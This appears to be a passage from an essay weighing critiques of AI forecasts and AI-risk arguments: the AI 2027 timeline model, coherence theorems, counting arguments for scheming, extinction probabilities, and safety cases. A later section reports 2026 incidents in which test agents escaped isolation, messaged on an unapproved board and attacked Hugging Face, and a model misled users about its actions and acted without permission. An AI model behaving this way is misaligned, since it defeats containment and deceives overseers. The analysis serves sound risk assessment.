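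A reader needs to know the model's faults to decide how far to rely on it, and a critic can point them out without building another model. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and gives her own guess and the model equal weight. The original time-horizon model gave about 55% with Lifland's numbers, which would raise her estimate to 37.5%. The corrected version gave about 30%, which would raise it only to 25%.

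If titotal expected AI 2027 to validate a forecast of something that didn't exist yet, that was unreasonable. But critics could fairly ask for a comparison of the model with the years before 2025, which would have taken little time. The forecasters made this comparison after fixing the bug, and found that the superexponential curve fitted the past quite well and the exponential one fitted worse. They put the good fit down largely to luck.

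### How much the critique changed the forecast

Along with the corrected 30%, the median moved 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. Direct fixes to mistakes that titotal had pointed out account for nine of those months. The corrections also included points from another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500, and a few that the authors found themselves.

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. With median settings and superexponential growth, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the authors explained the five years as follows:

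| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI in AI research before superhuman coders arrive | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

The interpolation bug explains only part of the second row. The authors had also assumed, without noticing, that software research doesn't get harder as it advances, and they had chosen an optimistic way of interpolating, which mattered about as much as the bug. On these figures, the bug accounts for less than a year of the five-year shift. The authors say titotal's comments influenced the new model in other ways too, but it would be wrong to say that the critique pushed the forecast back by five years.

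Newspapers made the change in the forecasts look bigger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, objects that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others compared the year the group had originally considered most likely with its new median. That year was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

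In April 2026, however, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median forecasts for an "automated coder" earlier. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had new data from METR, and now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. It rests on his judgement, and a critic could reasonably ask what Opus 4.6 did to justify it.

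### Three hours and six minutes

By May 2026 people could compare the original curves with a new measurement. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows the horizons that four simple curves, all starting from 15 minutes, give for early May. The simulations start in April 2025, but the 15-minute figure comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in late February.

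| Curve | Starting in April 2025 | Starting in late February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 54 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 1 h 51 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months | 2 h 21 min | 3 h 14 min |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.5 months | 3 h 17 min | 4 h 25 min |

The first row uses METR's long-term trend. The second and third rows are the AI 2027 curves without the extra speedup from AI research, which would raise them somewhat. The last row uses the faster pace that the AI 2027 supplement quoted for 2024 and 2025.

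The measured horizon is about three times what the long-term trend predicts. It is also longer than both AI 2027 curves predict if they start in April. If they start in February, the superexponential curve is only eight minutes off. But a plain exponential that starts in April and doubles about every 3.6 months also fits, giving exactly three hours and six minutes. A single measurement after 13 months isn't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or superexponential.

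METR had also changed its test suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The time people need for each task is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, although the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 50%. A 20% correction would raise a horizon of three hours and six minutes to about three hours and 43 minutes. Other reasonable choices in the analysis mostly lower the 80% horizons of recent models.

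titotal's main objections undercut the forecast, in Pollock's sense. They showed that the authors hadn't given good reasons for their curve, which isn't a reason to expect slow progress. Someone who read the critique in June 2025 and concluded that time horizons would grow more slowly than the authors said would have been wrong about the following year. The new measurement doesn't repair the argument for the curve either. The bug was still a bug, the withdrawn argument still pointed the wrong way, and nobody had yet justified the 10%.

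It also does little to establish the date of superhuman coding, which depends on the shape of the curve between three hours and a horizon of months or years, and on how long a horizon superhuman coding requires.

### Measuring the speedup instead

In August 2026 the authors stopped relying mainly on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people who disagree about how sharply the trend bends get very different dates. titotal had raised the problem with the trend's bend in June 2025. The critique may not have caused the change, since the authors had worked on such models for another year and could have learned the same thing from them.

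They now prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. In their simple version, they assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

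Critics can dispute each of these numbers and easily calculate the effect on the forecast. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true uplift today is 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or May 2029. If it is 1.04, the date is spring 2030. A big disagreement about today's uplift therefore moves the date by about two years, whereas changing α from 5% to 15% moved the date when the old curve reached infinity by five years.

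The group also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking and became slightly more confident. This agreement would be better evidence if different people had chosen the numbers for each method. AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without realizing it. It also says that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before settling on his own numbers for uplift.

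They also compared real events with their original story, and estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the story's predictions for 2026 had failed, such as that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects. The new forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown wouldn't show that they were wrong.

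As of 24 November 2026, the group's blog listed no newer timelines update (AI Futures Project). In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate from good uplift studies done every six months than from METR's horizons, but that no such studies existed. Much of the evidence for current uplift still comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimate their own speedup, and the authors think these estimates are probably too high.

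## Specific objections and the burden of proof in arguments about AI risk

titotal could rerun the AI 2027 code with a different starting value. Most arguments that advanced AI could escape human control are made of words, sometimes with a theorem in support, so critics have nothing to rerun. They can still say which step fails, and two critiques from 2023 and 2024 did so.

### A theorem with a missing premise

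Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected to an argument that writers on AI safety had been using for about fifteen years:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

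An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives every outcome a score and picks the option with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. People who use the argument often add that agents that maximize expected utility will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

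Thornley thinks the first line is false, and went through the theorems that people cite for it. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but dominated strategies don't appear in the theorem. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

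Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to choose something. Thornley's example is an agent that can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make the agent prefer the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

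The usual argument against such gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such arguments to defend Completeness as a requirement of rationality.

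Thornley answers that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. It loses nothing by doing this, because it never preferred the egg to the album. The answer assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Some readers objected that an agent with this rule has in effect started to prefer the album. That doesn't seem right, because it could still pick the egg if nobody had offered it the dollar first.

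A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* responded with a theorem, proving that if nobody can pump money out of an agent, its preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences isn't enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. The commenter then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but thought his definition was odd. In their view, an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions, and people had already criticized this particular summary.

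In the comment section, they still disagreed about whether other authors had made a serious mistake, but they agreed about the mathematics. They also agreed that coherence theorems alone are not enough to argue for AI risk, because one must first show that the AI will have goals. The objection doesn't show that advanced AI systems won't maximize expected utility, and Thornley doesn't claim that it does.

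Later writers have been more careful about the assumptions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) begins by stating that each action has one definite result and that the agent cares about the state of the world at a final time. Designers might now also use the missing premise. According to *On Money-Pump Arguments*, some partial proposals for AI systems that don't resist shutdown rely on agents with incomplete preferences.

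### Counting the ways to scheme

In AI safety, a schemer is a system that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a reason to expect schemers, called the counting argument:

1. A system with almost any long-term goal could get high scores in training by scheming.
2. A system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to get high scores.
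3. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network can match its training data in many ways, but only a few of them also give the right results on new data. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that memorize their examples and fail on everything else, but networks usually do well on new data.

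Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign answers to pairs. Almost all the ways that get the 992 sums right get most of the others wrong, yet the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that do almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data, so such networks exist and training normally avoids them.

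Like the 2SAT objection, the parody shows that the argument proves too much, but Belrose and Pope also say which step fails. Going from "there are more schemers" to "a schemer is more likely" assumes that training is equally likely to produce each possibility. This is the principle of indifference, and it gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of 50%.

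### "Spot the step"

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, replied that the critics had attacked a version he doesn't hold. He told them they would have "basically no chance" of passing an ideological Turing test for his view. He also asked readers to identify which step is wrong in the argument that a learner will memorize the points on a straight line because there are many ways to memorize them but only one way to implement the line.

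Hubinger answers that a line can be implemented in a huge number of ways. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. If the rule for a line takes 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 programs draw the line. If storing the points takes 12 bits, the remaining 8 determine the output everywhere else, so 256 programs memorize the points. Even if each of those 256 programs produces a different wrong pattern, the line has 128 times as many programs as all of them combined. If we count programs instead of patterns, we should expect networks to do well on new data, so the parody fails.

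That defends the method of counting but doesn't yet establish the conclusion about schemers. Somebody would still have to show that more programs scheme than don't, and Hubinger said he had no airtight mathematical argument for that. Another participant had talked to dozens of people about the critics' ideas and had never heard Hubinger's version from any of them. Proponents can't reasonably complain that critics answer a weaker argument if they leave their best one out of the places where critics look.

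Carlsmith gave a different reply. He had already said that the strict version of the argument isn't enough by itself. He preferred what he calls the hazy version, in which the number of ways to scheme is a reason to take scheming seriously until we know more about training. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a fairly high probability to Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about his dinner.

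On this view, the success of neural networks is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them handle new data well also makes them honest. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest reasons to think it does. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly when it sees a chance to escape. They then put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main objection undercuts an argument for scheming, but an estimate that low needs much stronger evidence against scheming than a few short suggestions.

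Participants eventually found something close to a crux. One reader had defended the parody with an experiment in which a program learned to run to the right in a video game, because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes answered that the fix worked because the program's wrong goal made it behave wrongly in training. A capable schemer would behave correctly in training whatever its goal, so more training examples wouldn't correct it.

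The same reader had given the post a very grudging +9 in a later review, but cut it to +1 because of Byrnes's comment. But Byrnes accepted that counting gives almost no evidence of danger if, for other reasons, training won't produce systems that understand their situation and have a motive to deceive. Researchers can study by experiment whether training will produce such systems. The dispute about counting continues. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, states the argument with the explicit condition that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

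### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Many critics call the whole idea of extinction from AI speculative without saying which step of the argument they reject. Sometimes the proponents have made it hard to be more specific. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that they neither lay out their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. If that is fair, critics can ask for the premises before they say which one is wrong.

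Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, turn the general complaint into several specific ones. They consider three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI:

- A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. But no past event is much like extinction from AI, and the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of other animals tells us little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
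- A forecaster can calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts, because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- A forecaster can use judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with excellent forecasting records. They spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

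Proponents can answer each of these objections, for example by naming a class of past events and showing that it predicts something. The essay is less specific when it calls the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" or compares them to a forecast that aliens will land, because a reader could say the same about any number they don't trust.

The most precise objection concerns track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks.

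Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, about 100,000 questions are enough, and only the roughly 1,000 that the second forecaster puts at 1% matter. About five of those events will happen, while the forecasts imply ten, so people can detect exaggeration. But they would learn it from ordinary rare events, and would still have to assume that skill at forecasting those carries over to extinction. The objection about past events is therefore stronger.

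A reader of the essay also objected that a probability of extinction doesn't show what the forecaster expects people to do to prevent it. An estimate may be low because the forecaster expects governments to act, in which case it would be a mistake to use it as a reason not to act. Policymakers need two estimates, one with the policy and one without.

Even rough estimates can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a policy would remove the risk completely. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as the policy's cost, the rule for unequal costs recommends the policy when the risk is above about 0.1%, and both medians from the tournament are. If extinction is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and the medians fall on opposite sides. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends using such probabilities in policy. (She works for Metaculus, a forecasting site.)

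Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI development, arguing that governments shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This rule is defensible for governments, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. They also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They had promised to argue for it in a later essay, but until then they were asking readers to accept the kind of claim they had just criticized.

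### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI risk either way. More evidence has appeared since then. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

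OpenAI later cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

| What a critic might ask to see | Have the incidents shown it? |
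|---|---|
| AI agents attacking a real company without permission | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| A model misleading users about its own actions | Yes, in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| A model hiding its goals during training in order to gain power later | No |
| AI causing a catastrophe | No |

A critic who said in 2024 that agents would never do the first of these without being instructed to should admit they were wrong. But the last row is a catastrophe, which nobody can show in advance, so a critic who accepts nothing less is demanding particular proof.

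People are most likely to read too much into the attack when they consider the third row. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score is dangerous, but it needn't have any plan beyond the test. The agents were also taking part in a hacking exercise, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often agents break into systems during office work. Because the agents were exchanging messages, the 700 attackers aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence.

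Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that training tends to produce schemers. If an attack like this would be 90% likely in that case, and 60% likely if training only produces agents that will do almost anything for a score, the attack should raise that estimate to about 14%. Whatever the numbers, the attack can't be strong evidence for scheming if score-chasing explains it nearly as well.

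The incident counts much more heavily against the claim that isolating agents in a computer environment is enough to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) draws this conclusion. One escape refutes the claim that isolation always works, but even many escapes from tests wouldn't establish how likely extinction is.

### "Prove it is dangerous" and "prove it is safe"

Developers can demand that critics prove an AI system is dangerous before anyone restricts it, while critics can demand proof that it is safe before anyone uses it. Neither demand can be fully met, because nobody can show a disaster that hasn't happened, and no test could establish that a system will never do harm.

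An AI system stays in use while its safety is disputed if critics have to prove danger, but not if developers have to prove safety. As with drugs, the choice of who has to prove their case should depend on how much harm would come from allowing a dangerous system or withholding a safe one. That harm differs a lot between a spell checker and a system that can break into companies' computer networks.

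AI developers should supply most of the evidence, as drug companies do, because most outside critics can only use the finished product. So for systems that could do serious damage, it is fair to ask the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low for a stated use with stated safeguards. Critics should then say where the developer's argument fails.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in other dangerous industries already write arguments of this kind, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems use them to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means only that the risk is acceptable, so a safety case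 doesn't have to prove that nothing can go wrong.

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of these with evidence. Many assurance engineers, who write and review these cases, also record defeaters, which are named reasons why the case might fail. Engineers use Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters and add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence itself.

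Suppose a company claims that its agents won't attack outside computers during a training run. It ran 300 test episodes without an attack, and its staff watch the agents and can stop them.

| Defeater | Kind | Who should answer it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents attacked a company last summer | Rebutting | The company, by showing what has changed since then |
| The tests were much shorter than real training episodes | Undermining | The company, with longer tests |
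| Staff may not recognize an attack in time to stop it | Undercutting | An outside team, by staging attacks without warning the staff |

The engineers keep each defeater in the record, along with the evidence that removed it or a note that it is still open. This prevents two of the problems with unfocused doubt: critics repeating a point without addressing the recorded answer, and the company quietly forgetting a point it never answered.

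If the true chance of an attack were one in 1,000 per episode, the company's 300 tests would still all come out clean about 74% of the time, but a training run of 10,000 episodes would produce about ten attacks. A critic who points this out doesn't have to show that the agents are dangerous, because the company's own numbers don't support its claim.

Some engineers measure progress by the share of defeaters they have removed. This helps them see what work is left, but removing nine out of ten doesn't make a system 90% safe, since the tenth may be the one that matters. Their list of defeaters may also leave out the most important one. Reviewers in the *British Medical Journal* experiment missed most of the planted weaknesses, and a company's staff have more reason to overlook faults than those reviewers did, which is a good argument for letting outsiders add to the list.

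### What OpenAI now says it must show

AI companies have made such promises before. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a survey from 2025, quotes one company's promise to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

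After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). This puts the burden of proof on the developer earlier than a rule about releases would, so a run could be stopped without a critic having to prove that the partly trained model is dangerous.

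The company doesn't claim to meet the standard of aviation or nuclear power. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says that a rigorous case is harder to make for AI models because new kinds of complexity appear at each level of ability. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't justify accepting a weaker case for a more dangerous system. If a serious defeater is too hard for the developer to answer, that is a reason against continuing.

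By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. These decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. So the company writes the case and mostly people within the same organization judge it, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug.

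*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could serve as an outside judge. It expresses doubt that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but says that following them fully would be far better than current practice. A jointly run body would be more independent than a single company's committee, though its members would share an interest in lenient rules.

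OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before their systems pass agreed levels of ability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what counts as passing, so a developer can't know what evidence to collect and a critic can't show that a model has failed.
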